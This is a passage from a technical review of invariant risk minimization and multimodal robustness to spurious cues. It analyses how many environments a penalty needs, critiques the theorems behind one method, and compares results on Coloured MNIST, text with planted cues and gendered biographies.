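The two versions perform almost equally. On MUStARD, a difference of 0.3 points would be about two clips even if the test set included all 690. On CMU-MOSI, each version scores higher on one measure. Removing the invariance penalty lowers the first CMU-MOSI score to 86.7%, so either version appears to help there, and the choice between them matters much less.

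This comparison provides little evidence about KL itself, because only MUStARD tests the KL penalty. The two sentiment datasets are regression tasks, on which the version with predictors compares scores instead. All the test sets are also in-distribution, so the comparison doesn't show which version carries over better to new distributions.

### Finding the modality that carries a cue

Separate predictors can also reveal which modality a model relies on. *UniMod* (2026) gives an example from medical diagnosis using images and text. Ordinary joint training reduced the loss of the fused prediction to 0.026, but the loss from the image alone stayed at 0.774, so the model had fit the labels without learning to diagnose from the image. In one comparison, the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing) was 0.91 for the text alone and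 0.33 for the image alone. Training each modality with its own loss cut the gap between them from 0.58 to 0.06.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies the same idea to reward models that take in images and text. Models trained on the text alone did well on in-distribution tests and poorly on OOD ones, which showed that the shortcut came from the text. A training method based on this finding raised average accuracy over six OOD scenarios from 68.1% to 78.5%.

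But such tests do not show which cue within a modality the predictor uses, as *UniMod* acknowledges. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) gives examples of spurious cues in sentiment data: black clothing, a white background, and neutral words that happened to accompany one sentiment in training. A predictor that receives only the picture can use the black clothing as easily as the smile. To find out which it uses, researchers have to edit one and leave the other unchanged.

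Which modality is unreliable also depends on the new environment. In the example of the smiling critic, the words were the content feature and the smile was the cue. But words did not help when Dong and colleagues trained models on English clips from CMU-MOSI and tested them on a Chinese collection. For all nine training methods, removing the words at test time either left binary accuracy unchanged or raised it, by up to 3.3 points.

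### When joint training neglects a modality

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that a joint model often does worse than the best single-modality model, although in theory it could do at least as well by ignoring the other inputs. On Kinetics, a collection of clips showing 400 human actions, a network given only the video frames reached 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound reduced this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (the movement of each point between frames) reduced it to 70.0%. The joint networks fitted the training data better but did worse on new clips. The modalities also overfitted at different speeds, so no single training schedule suited them all.

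Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, adds a predictor for each modality alongside the fused one and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. Each weight is proportional to G/O², where G is the recent improvement on held-out data and O is the growth in the gap between training and held-out loss. If two predictors improve equally but one overfits twice as fast, that one gets a quarter of the other's weight. With sound and video frames, this raised accuracy on Kinetics to 75.8%.

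To test what the encoders had learned, Du and colleagues froze each one after training and fitted a new linear classifier to its output. On VGG-Sound, a collection of video clips with sound, the picture encoder supported 23.2% accuracy after training alone and 15.6% after joint training. On UCF101, a set of action videos, accuracy with the optical-flow encoder dropped from 75.0% to 48.1%. They explain that the joint network learns the strongest features of either modality first, and once these fit the training labels, nothing pushes it to learn the rest. This matters for robustness because the neglected features may be the ones that still work when conditions change.

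Separate training also has a drawback: it cannot learn paired features. Du and colleagues suggest training the encoders separately, then comparing the average of their predictions with a linear classifier that receives both representations. If the classifier is better, they recommend joint training with a term that keeps its encoders close to the separately trained ones. Otherwise, they recommend averaging the predictions.

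More recent work supports averaging for ordinary classification. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) found that ensembles of separately trained networks generally beat joint networks with the same number of parameters. When one modality was much weaker, small ensembles did best without networks for that modality. In one such test, those networks began to help only when the ensemble had at least four members. These comparisons measured ordinary accuracy, so they do not show whether averaging is more robust to new conditions.

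### Separate and joint training in new environments

Yarici and AlRegib tested separate and joint training under a real distribution shift. They used EPIC-Kitchens, which contains video and sound of cooking actions in three kitchens. They trained on two kitchens and tested on the third, repeating this so that each kitchen was used once for testing.

| Model | Familiar kitchens | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|
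| Video network trained alone | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Video encoder from joint training, used alone | 73.3% | 56.5% |
| Joint model, video and sound | 77.2% | 59.1% |
| Joint model with MER-DG | 76.9% | 62.8% |

Adding sound improved results by 0.8 points in familiar kitchens and worsened them by 0.4 points in new ones. The 0.4-point drop is too small to show that video alone is better, but adding sound clearly didn't help ordinary joint training in new kitchens.

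Yarici and AlRegib blame coincidences between the modalities. In a quiet kitchen, the sound of chopping matches the movement of the knife exactly, and a joint model can learn to rely on that match, which breaks down in a noisy kitchen. The results in the table only partly support this explanation. Joint training lowered the video encoder's score by 3.2 points in familiar kitchens and 2.9 in new ones. If the main problem were features that work only in familiar kitchens, the loss should be larger in new ones. The similar losses suggest that the encoder learned less overall, as Du and colleagues describe, or came to depend on the sound everywhere.

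With MER-DG, the joint model scored 3.4 points higher in new kitchens than video alone, so the sound was useful and abandoning joint training would have wasted it. The same terms made no difference to a video network trained alone, so they seem to correct a problem specific to joint training. The comparison does not include an average of separately trained video and sound networks, which would be the natural alternative.

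Joint training did better than video alone in a test by Dong and colleagues on HAC, a dataset in which people, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. Each group in turn served as the new environment. Ordinary joint training with sound averaged 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for video alone. The advantage came from the animals and cartoons, while on people video alone was ahead by 77.4% to 75.9%. The overall lead is modest, since the joint model's average had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across random starts.

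Joint training does not always seem to damage the encoders. *Bridging Domain Generalization to Multimodal Domain Generalization via Unified Representations* (2025) reports 71.64% for a jointly trained model tested on video alone, compared with 71.12% for a model trained only on video. The two models used different training methods, so this half-point difference is weak evidence about the effect of joint training itself.

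The larger gains come from *IVT-Guard* (2026), a detector of AI-generated content. Training one model on images, videos and texts raised OOD accuracy over single-modality models by 1.1 points on images, 2.7 on videos and 9.3 on texts. But each example contains only one modality, so the model cannot rely on one and neglect another. This suggests that sharing a network between modalities is not harmful in itself, and that problems arise when a model can predict the same label from any of several modalities.

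A joint model can apply its invariance penalty to each modality before combining them, as CmIR does, or to the combined representation. *MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options using real environments and several methods, including MMD. With transformer encoders, penalising each modality separately was better on EPIC-Kitchens (66.9% to 65.7%), while penalising the combined representation was better on HAC (80.3% to 76.7%).

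Zhan and colleagues attribute this to how stable the relations between modalities are. Kitchens differ mostly in their surroundings, so sound and picture are related in much the same way in all of them. A cartoon animal may sound nothing like a real one, in which case aligning each modality separately can force a false match. This is plausible, but the gaps were almost the same without MMD (1.2 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 4.0 on HAC), so they must come mostly from other differences between the two arrangements.

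The placement of the penalty mattered more in face anti-spoofing, where a model has to tell a live face from a photograph or mask using colour, depth and infrared images. Adding MMD to each modality separately raised the average error from 18.7% to 22.5%, while adding it after combining the modalities cut the error from 19.1% to 14.4%. Much of the difference came from one of the three test sets, on which the model with separate penalties had an error of 55.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

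## How many environments, and how different, a penalty needs

A penalty anywhere in the network can remove a cue only if the training environments show that the cue is unstable. Two environments were enough in the regression with X₁ and X₂, which has only one cue. Real inputs contain many cues, and changes in one can hide changes in another.

### More environments than cues

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyze the linear case with unlimited data. The label is +1 or −1, and each content feature is a fixed multiple of the label plus Gaussian noise. Each cue has the same form, but its multiple changes between environments. Rosenfeld et al. prove that, apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best content-only rule if and only if there are more environments than cues.

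To see why, suppose praise is +1, complaint is −1, and all the noise has variance 1. The table gives the multiple for two cues (a smile and cheerful music) and for their sum.

| Environment | Smile | Music | Smile + music |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With only A and B, each cue's link to the label changes between environments, but their sum has the same link in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM does not penalize it. The sum classifies 98% of clips correctly, compared with 84% for a content feature whose multiple is 1, so IRM's training objective favors using it. V-REx does not penalize the sum either, because its losses are equal in the two environments. If both cues then reverse in a new environment, the sum alone is right about 2% of the time. Adding environment C solves the problem, because no weighted sum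 of the two cues has the same link to the label in all three environments.

The sum in this example uses no content but still outperforms the content feature in both training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such rules exist whenever there are too few environments and the cues are strong enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues earlier gave a sufficient number of environments for linear regression. With 5 content features and 10 cues, that number is 13, compared with 11 in the newer result for classification. Most datasets have far fewer environments, and the kitchen experiments in the previous section used two for training.

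In non-linear models, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that first checks whether the cues have values typical of some training environment. If so, it uses only content; otherwise, it uses the ERM rule, which also uses the cues. Almost every training input is typical, so the network looks invariant in training and its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. With 150 cues, one version of this network departs from the content rule on at most one training input in about 140 million.

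In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input is atypical, so the network behaves like ERM in the kind of environment where invariance was supposed to help. If the cues reverse strongly enough, it gets more than 97% of inputs wrong. V-REx and other alternatives to IRM fail under similar constructions.

This proves that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the network in effect memorise them.

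### A rule that IRMv1 cannot reject

IRMv1 can also fail where IRM itself succeeds. Kamath and colleagues show this with an idealised Coloured MNIST, where the model's only inputs are the digit's shape class and colour. Shape fails to match the label in 10% of examples in every environment. Colour fails to match it in 20% of examples in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

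The labels are again +1 and −1. All three trained rules in the table predict the class that the shape indicates, but their confidence depends on whether the colour agrees with the shape. Losses are half the squared error, and the IRMv1 row is for an unlimited penalty weight.

| Rule | Confidence, colour agrees | Confidence, colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
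| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and raising the penalty weight makes this worse. The cause is the single multiplier in its penalty. The best confidence levels for the two cases are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. IRM would reject the third rule because a predictor free to adjust each level separately would change them differently in each environment. IRMv1 only checks whether scaling both levels together would help, and it wouldn't, because one level is slightly too high and the other too low, so the errors cancel.

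They cancel at every colour error rate, so adding environments cannot expose the rule. Here, IRMv1 picks the shape-only rule only if colour's average error rate in training is between about 29% and 71%, a range in which colour is a poor predictor. The algebra also explains why the original benchmark, Coloured MNIST, did not reveal the problem. Its shape error rate is 25%, and among rules that treat the two classes symmetrically, these false solutions exist only if that rate is below about 15% or above about 85%.

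When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the 10% error rate, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two did about equally well. The idealised calculation predicts that IRMv1 should do worse.

Their results for IRM proper are more encouraging. If the inputs take finitely many values and their probabilities vary smoothly enough with some underlying setting (as an analytic function), almost any two environments identify every invariant rule. This is because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and two typical environments rule out every wrong grouping. The count of environments and cues above differs because it involves continuous features, which can be combined in infinitely many ways, so two environments always leave some combination of two cues, such as smile-plus-music, that they cannot rule out. The result also fails if the probabilities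 are only continuous in the underlying setting, because the links may start to change just outside the range of the training environments.

All of this assumes exact probabilities. In one test, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. With an unlimited penalty weight, the only rule that then satisfied IRMv1 was the one that always predicts 0. It is therefore a mistake to keep raising the penalty weight on a fixed dataset to get closer to true invariance.

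### Networks that fit the training data perfectly

As Krueger and colleagues saw, memorising the training examples drives IRMv1's penalty towards zero. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, turn this into a bound. If the training losses add up to at most δ, then in every environment

(slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier)² ≤ 2Lδ,

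where L limits how fast the slope can change. The reason is simple. If the slope is g, a small change in the multiplier lowers the loss by at least g²/2L. A loss of at most δ cannot fall by more than δ, since it is never negative, so g² is at most 2Lδ.

The bound applies whatever features the network uses. With squared error and labels of ±1, L is about 2 for a network that fits well, so a total loss of 0.001 keeps each squared slope below about 0.004. At zero loss the penalty is also zero, whatever its weight. This doesn't happen in the small regression, because label noise keeps the loss of every linear rule well above zero, but a large network can memorise the noise and bring its training loss close to zero.

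Yoshida and Slavakis make the penalty harder to satisfy by squaring the slope for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes no longer cancel within an environment. They then use a method from Krueger and colleagues to imitate environments more extreme than the real ones. The new penalty is a weighted sum of the environments' penalties, with weights that add up to 1 but may include negative values. Suppose the two environments have penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 and the lowest weight allowed is −1. In the worst case, the new penalty is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, as if there were a third environment beyond the first on the line from the second to the first. Another version adds the variance of the penalties instead.

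They tested the first version on a regression with five content features, five cues and two environments. The number e sets the spread of both the content features and the noise in the cues. The table shows the mean squared error in the learned weights, whose correct values are 1 for content and 0 for cues.

| e in the two environments | Content, IRMv1 | Content, extrapolated | Cues, IRMv1 | Cues, extrapolated |
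|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Extrapolation helps in every row, most clearly in the second. Results in the first row varied widely between runs. But extrapolation is not enough for the most similar pair of environments: the content error of 1.01 in the last row is about the same as the error of 1 from a rule that gives the content features no weight. Extrapolation exaggerates differences that the environments already have, so it cannot expose a cue that never varies.

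It does not remove the problem of memorisation either. If the network fits every example perfectly, the slope for every example is zero, and so is the new penalty. On Coloured MNIST, IRMv1's penalty fell almost to zero late in training, while training with the new penalties kept the original slope penalty higher and gave better test scores. That suggests the new penalties delay overfitting, though the bound still applies to them.

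Squaring before averaging also gives the correct rule a nonzero penalty when the labels are noisy, a drawback that Yoshida and Slavakis do not discuss. In the regression with X₁ and X₂, the rule that uses only X₁ has penalties of 400 and 1,600 in the two environments. The ERM rule, which relies almost entirely on the cue, has penalties of 73 and 148. The ERM rule also has the lower loss, so no penalty weight would make this method select the X₁ rule.

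### How different the environments must be

A count of environments ignores how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure environment diversity with a number γ. Let m_{e,j}(x) be the average value of cue j in environment e among inputs whose content is x. Then

γ² = average over x of max_j [ max_e m_{e,j}(x) − min_e m_{e,j}(x) ]².

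γ is the typical size of the largest shift in any cue's average, with content held fixed. Suppose the label is a content feature x, which has variance 1, plus noise, and smiles average 0.9 times the label in one collection and 0.6 times in another. Among clips with the same x, the average smile is 0.9x in the first collection and 0.6x in the second. The difference is 0.3x, and x has variance 1, so γ is 0.3.

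A large γ is not enough. Environments A and B differ a good deal in both smiles and music, but the sum of the two does not change. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require that the vectors of differences in the cues' multiples, one for each pair of environments, span all the cue dimensions. A and B give only the vector (1, −1), so they cannot reveal reliance on the sum. Adding C supplies the missing direction.

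If k of the d dimensions are content, the other d − k are cues. A set of |E| environments gives at most |E| − 1 independent differences, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues reached the same count. CmIR's feature vectors on CMU-MOSI have 150 dimensions. If 10 of them were content, the condition would require 141 environments for each modality.

The condition is sufficient, but fewer environments can work if the cues have a simpler structure. In most of their simulations, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, 4 of them content, and 4 environments, where the condition would require 17. Each feature was entirely content or entirely cue, so the task was to pick the right four. When γ was 0.1, 20% of the features picked were content, the same share expected from picking at random, so the environments didn't help. Raising γ to 0.6 increased the share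 to 100%.

With enough directions covered, diversity determines how much data is necessary. The critical number of examples per environment is

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

The numerator is the number of free parameters needed to specify which k-dimensional part of the input is content. Each example carries information about these parameters in proportion to γ². If n, the number of examples per environment, is below n*/2, no method can reliably find the content features, however much computing power it uses. Above 2n*, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n|E|γ²).

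Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. Multiplying both sides by |E| shows that the total number of examples required does not depend on the number of environments. Once the environments cover every direction, splitting the same data into more environments helps only if the new ones differ more.

The constant in the formula is unknown, so the formula gives ratios, not actual sample sizes. It assumes Gaussian data, environments that change only the cues' links to the label, and enough variation along even the least exposed direction. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the problem is well behaved near the correct answer, which they do not derive in general.

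### The cost of searching

Even with enough diverse data, finding the content features may take too much computation. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach a target accuracy. Exhaustive search is easy with 4 content features among 20, because there are only 4,845 combinations to try, but with 10 among 150 there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

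They also prove a hardness result under a strong assumption. They assume there is a prediction problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features, and that exhaustive search can find this combination from a reasonable amount of data but no polynomial-time algorithm can. They then copy the problem into two environments and add a cue whose link to the label differs between them. The invariant direction is now the hidden combination, so any polynomial-time algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem.

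The assumption resembles accepted beliefs about related problems, such as finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it follows directly from them. The construction also has little to do with cues, because the cue is a single known input that anyone could delete, and the hidden combination would be just as hard to find without it. The result shows that invariant learning can be hard because content is hard to find, which is weaker than showing that cues are hard to separate from content.

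Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result on that question in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They show that, for linear regression in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether some non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. This holds even when the exact covariances are known and the environments are diverse enough to determine the answer. So an efficient general method exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

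In this case, invariance does cause the difficulty, because ordinary least squares on the same covariances is easy to solve. The proof encodes logical puzzles as regression problems, and there is no evidence that real data resemble the hardest of these puzzles.

Gu and colleagues penalize each input's weight in proportion to a bound on how much the predictions vary between environments when that input is included. The user chooses how many inputs to examine together, which determines how much computation the method needs. If the variables have a suitably simple structure, examining a few at a time is enough to recover the causal rule. Increasing the penalty moves the solution gradually from pooled least squares to that rule, much as anchor regression allows a choice between the extremes.

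### Environments made by adding noise

CmIR's environments fail the diversity test. Random noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else, so among clips with the same clean content, the average smile is the same at every noise strength. The shift in averages that γ measures is therefore zero. The vectors of differences between environments are also all zero, so using five noise strengths covers no more directions than using one.

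Zhou and colleagues prove that content cannot be identified when the cues' multiples are the same in all environments. Their proof relies on the environments then having identical distributions, so it does not apply once added noise makes the distributions differ. That difference still does not separate cue from content, because it affects both in the same way. The earlier two-feature example shows this, where the content feature is the label plus noise of variance 1 and the cue is the label plus noise of variance 0.25.

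| Strength of added noise | Content's correlation with label | Cue's correlation with label | Best weight on content alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Both correlations fall towards zero. The cue's falls further only because it starts higher, and if the two noise variances were swapped, the content feature would look like the less stable feature. The last column is stronger evidence against the claim that CmIR learns an invariant link. The best weight on the content feature drops from 0.50 to 0.04, so applying IRM strictly to these environments would reject content along with the cue.

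Zhou and colleagues suggest training an ordinary model first, then measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments. If the variation is small, they recommend collecting more diverse environments before blaming the algorithm. This is good advice for real environments, but the diagnostic can mislead when the environments are noisy copies. The correlations for noisy copies in the table above vary by 0.5 and 0.7, which would suggest plenty of diversity even though the cue's underlying link to the label never changes.

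Lin and colleagues showed with their two-world example that pooled inputs and labels are not enough to identify the spurious cue. Their method uses additional information about the examples to learn how to divide them into environments, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work.

### CmIR's theorems

Mai and Han support CmIR with three theorems. In the first, they conclude that a representation contains only causal features if the label's distribution given that representation is the same in every environment. Smile-plus-music is a counterexample for environments A and B. A representation that is the same for every clip is also a counterexample if praise is equally common in all environments, as their causal model assumes.

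In their second theorem, Mai and Han claim that with very large penalty weights, the invariant part Z becomes independent of the environment. They start from a stable prediction rule and argue that if the distribution of Z differed between environments, the overall distribution of labels would have to differ too, and that it doesn't.

This step is wrong because different distributions can give the same average. Let Z be Gaussian with mean 0 in both environments, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second, and let the label be the sign of Z. Both environments have the same prediction rule, and half the labels are positive in each. But Z still depends on the environment, since its absolute value exceeds 2 about 5% of the time in the first and 32% in the second.

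The example contradicts the theorem as well as its proof. If Z is the input, its sign is the content and its size varies with the environment, which fits the causal model that Mai and Han assume. The encoder can copy the whole input into the invariant part and output a constant as the "spurious" part. Prediction and reconstruction are then perfect, the prediction rule is stable, and the two parts share no information, so every term in the theorem's objective is at its minimum. But the invariant part still contains everything that varies with the environment.

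Another claim in the second theorem is that the "spurious" part adds nothing to predicting the label. The proof requires environments varied enough to reveal every spurious feature, and adding noise does not guarantee that much variation.

The third theorem states that a predictor using invariant representations has a strictly lower worst-case risk in new environments than one using the raw features. But Mai and Han assume that the label's distribution given the representation is the same in all possible environments, including unseen ones. The theorem therefore cannot help answer the main question, which is whether training on a few environments produces such a representation.

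Even with that assumption, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose shape errs 25% of the time in every environment, and colour errs 10% of the time in one test environment and 20% in the other. The link between shape and label is invariant, but the shape rule's worst error is 25% and the colour rule's is 20%. The proof also assumes that an invariant rule has the same risk everywhere. Kamath and colleagues give a counterexample with two rules that have invariant links to the label. One rule's loss is always 0.47, while the other's ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second rule's loss is near the low end of that range in the training environments, IRM picks that rule, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

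The proof depends on a condition that the theorem's statement omits. The raw predictor's risk must vary between test environments by more than the number of those environments multiplied by an error term. Mai and Han consider this realistic because distribution shifts are often large. But part of the error term is proportional to the amount of input information that the invariant representation leaves out, including the spurious cues, so the condition becomes harder to meet as CmIR removes more.

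## Results when the spurious cue was planted by the experimenters

Invariance penalties have had their best results in tests where researchers planted the spurious cue, starting with Coloured MNIST. In these tests, researchers know exactly what the model should ignore, and they can make the cue vary between training environments as much as the theory requires.

### Coloured MNIST

In Coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, then made colour disagree with the final label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test set. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. They compared ERM and IRM with a model that received only greyscale images.

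| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect shape rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned mostly colour. A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, close to ERM's scores. IRM scored almost 50 points higher than ERM in the test, but it did not completely stop relying on colour. The greyscale model did about equally well in training and test, while IRM's score dropped by 3.9 points from training to test and ended up 6.1 points below the greyscale model's test score.

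The comparison also favoured IRM. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experimenters chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, but tried random settings for IRM and kept those with the best minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. The reversed test data therefore helped to choose IRM's penalty weight. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the search had 50 trials and selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied after 190 warm-up iterations.

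For a fairer comparison, Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with settings drawn from the same random distribution. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so the search alone does not explain its advantage on this benchmark. But choosing the settings by the training objective would have led to a model with a notably higher test loss than a rule that always outputs 0. The penalty can remove the colour cue, but the settings that do so could not be identified from the training data, a problem that also affects tests on natural data.

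Without good settings, IRMv1 can fail completely. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRMv1 trained with a plain penalty had a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two versions of Coloured MNIST, the same as answering 50% every time. A Lagrangian version of the training did no better on the first test set. On the second, its test loss was 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM and 0.24 for a reference model without the cue.

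In their other experiment, a set of linear simulations with ten content features and ten cues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight using one of the three training environments rather than a new one. IRM estimated the model's weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. These linear models, with 1,000 examples per environment, are much easier to fit correctly than a network trained on images.

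### Three ways to plant a cue in text

In Coloured MNIST the colour depends on the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduced a version in which the colour instead depends on whether the label was flipped. Colour alone then can't be used to predict the label, but it indicates when the digit's shape is likely to be misleading.

Grunenwald and colleagues made a similar comparison with text. They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews, which the model classifies as helpful or unhelpful; news articles on four topics; and film plots, which are either thrillers or romances. For each dataset they created a cue in three ways:

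- The label determines the cue. They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before every "the", "of" and similar word. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the real content would not be too easy to use.
- A hidden variable affects both the label and the cue. It pushed some training labels towards a particular class and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
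- Selection links the cue to the label. They inserted nothing, but kept mostly typical examples, such as long romances and short thrillers, or helpful reviews with high star ratings. Typical examples made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

The OOD test reversed each cue completely. Every inserted word indicated the wrong class or the wrong value of the hidden variable, and every selected text was atypical. The table gives accuracy on familiar data and on this test, averaged over three runs.

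| Source of cue | Dataset | ERM, familiar | IRM, familiar | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | Film plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | Book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Hidden variable | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
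| Hidden variable | Film plots | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Film plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did better on all nine reversed tests, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and worse on all nine familiar ones, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The average gain was 32.5 points and the average loss was 5.2. This is a good trade-off for anyone who expects a reversal, and the result does not seem to depend on a particular dataset.

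However, a complete reversal is the most favourable test for IRM. If the familiar and reversed texts in the first row differ only in how often the inserted word matches the label (80% of the time in the familiar texts, never in the reversed ones), accuracy changes linearly with that percentage. If the word matched half the time, and so carried no information, IRM's lead would be about 17 points instead of 55.5. If it matched more than about 73% of the time, ERM would be more accurate.

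### What the text results depend on

The wrong training labels account for much of ERM's failure. Grunenwald and colleagues repeated the tests with different amounts of label noise. The next table gives accuracy on the reversed test when the label determines the cue, averaged over two cue strengths, with a penalty weight of 100.

| Dataset | ERM, no wrong labels | IRM, no wrong labels | ERM, 20% wrong | IRM, 20% wrong |
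|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 41.2% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 67.2% |
| News | 80.7% | 73.3% | 41.0% | 80.2% |
| Film plots | 51.6% | 68.5% | 14.9% | 73.3% |

IRM hardly depends on clean labels, but ERM relies more on the cue as the labels get noisier, because the content then explains fewer of them. With correct labels, IRM's lead over ERM shrinks to 26 points on book reviews and 17 on film plots, and ERM leads by 7 on news. The text of a news article identifies its topic so well that ERM relies little on the inserted word.

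Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight using the reversed test, as was done with Coloured MNIST. They compared OOD accuracy at weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and settled on 100. This probably inflates IRM's scores somewhat, but it does not explain the overall result. For cues that came from the label or from selection, all four weights beat ERM in every case except news with correct labels, where only a weight of 75 barely beat it.

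The hidden-variable results are less certain. In the table for this search, ERM beats IRM for every dataset, weight and noise level when the cue comes from a hidden variable. On film plots with 20% wrong labels, for example, ERM scores 79.6% and IRM 75.5%. This contradicts both the main results, where IRM wins all three hidden-variable tests, and the accompanying statement that IRM consistently outperforms ERM. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is unclear which numbers are right.

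The model was also unusually simple. A frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and ERM and IRM trained only a linear predictor on top of it. The comparison is clean because the two methods differ only in their objective. But because DistilBERT was frozen, the penalty could only change how the predictor weighted those numbers.

A linear predictor this small also cannot memorise its training data, because the book reviews supply 80,000 examples for its 768 weights. The training loss therefore stays well above zero, and the penalty keeps working. Yoshida and Slavakis showed that the penalty can vanish in a large network that fits every example. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when the whole language model is trained.

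The amount of data may also explain why small differences between environments were enough. In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) found that IRMv1 does better on Coloured MNIST as the cue varies more between training environments. Grunenwald and colleagues saw the same trend in text, but a minimal gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue. With about 40,000 book reviews in each environment, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two agreement rates by only 0.25 percentage points, so a true gap of one point is visible. With a few hundred clips per environment, a gap that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

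### Gender in biographies

Inserted words are artificial cues, so Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The model had to distinguish a profession whose biographies are mostly of men from one whose biographies are mostly of women, such as physician and nurse. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns reveal it.

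Gender is a natural cue in the biographies, but the experimenters set its strength. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test data it never matched, so all the physicians were women and all the nurses were men. They also made 25% of the training labels wrong, because professional vocabulary otherwise predicts the profession too well for a model to rely on gender.

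Across ten pairs of professions, accuracy on the reversed test averaged 43.35% with ERM and 78.78% with IRM. IRM was ahead on every pair, although its 6.6-point lead on DJs and paralegals had a standard deviation of 13.2 points across three runs. ERM relies on gender most when the professions are hard to tell apart by other means. Its accuracy averaged 28.3% on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4% on the five least similar pairs, compared with 72.3% and 85.3% for IRM.

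IRM improved accuracy on attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

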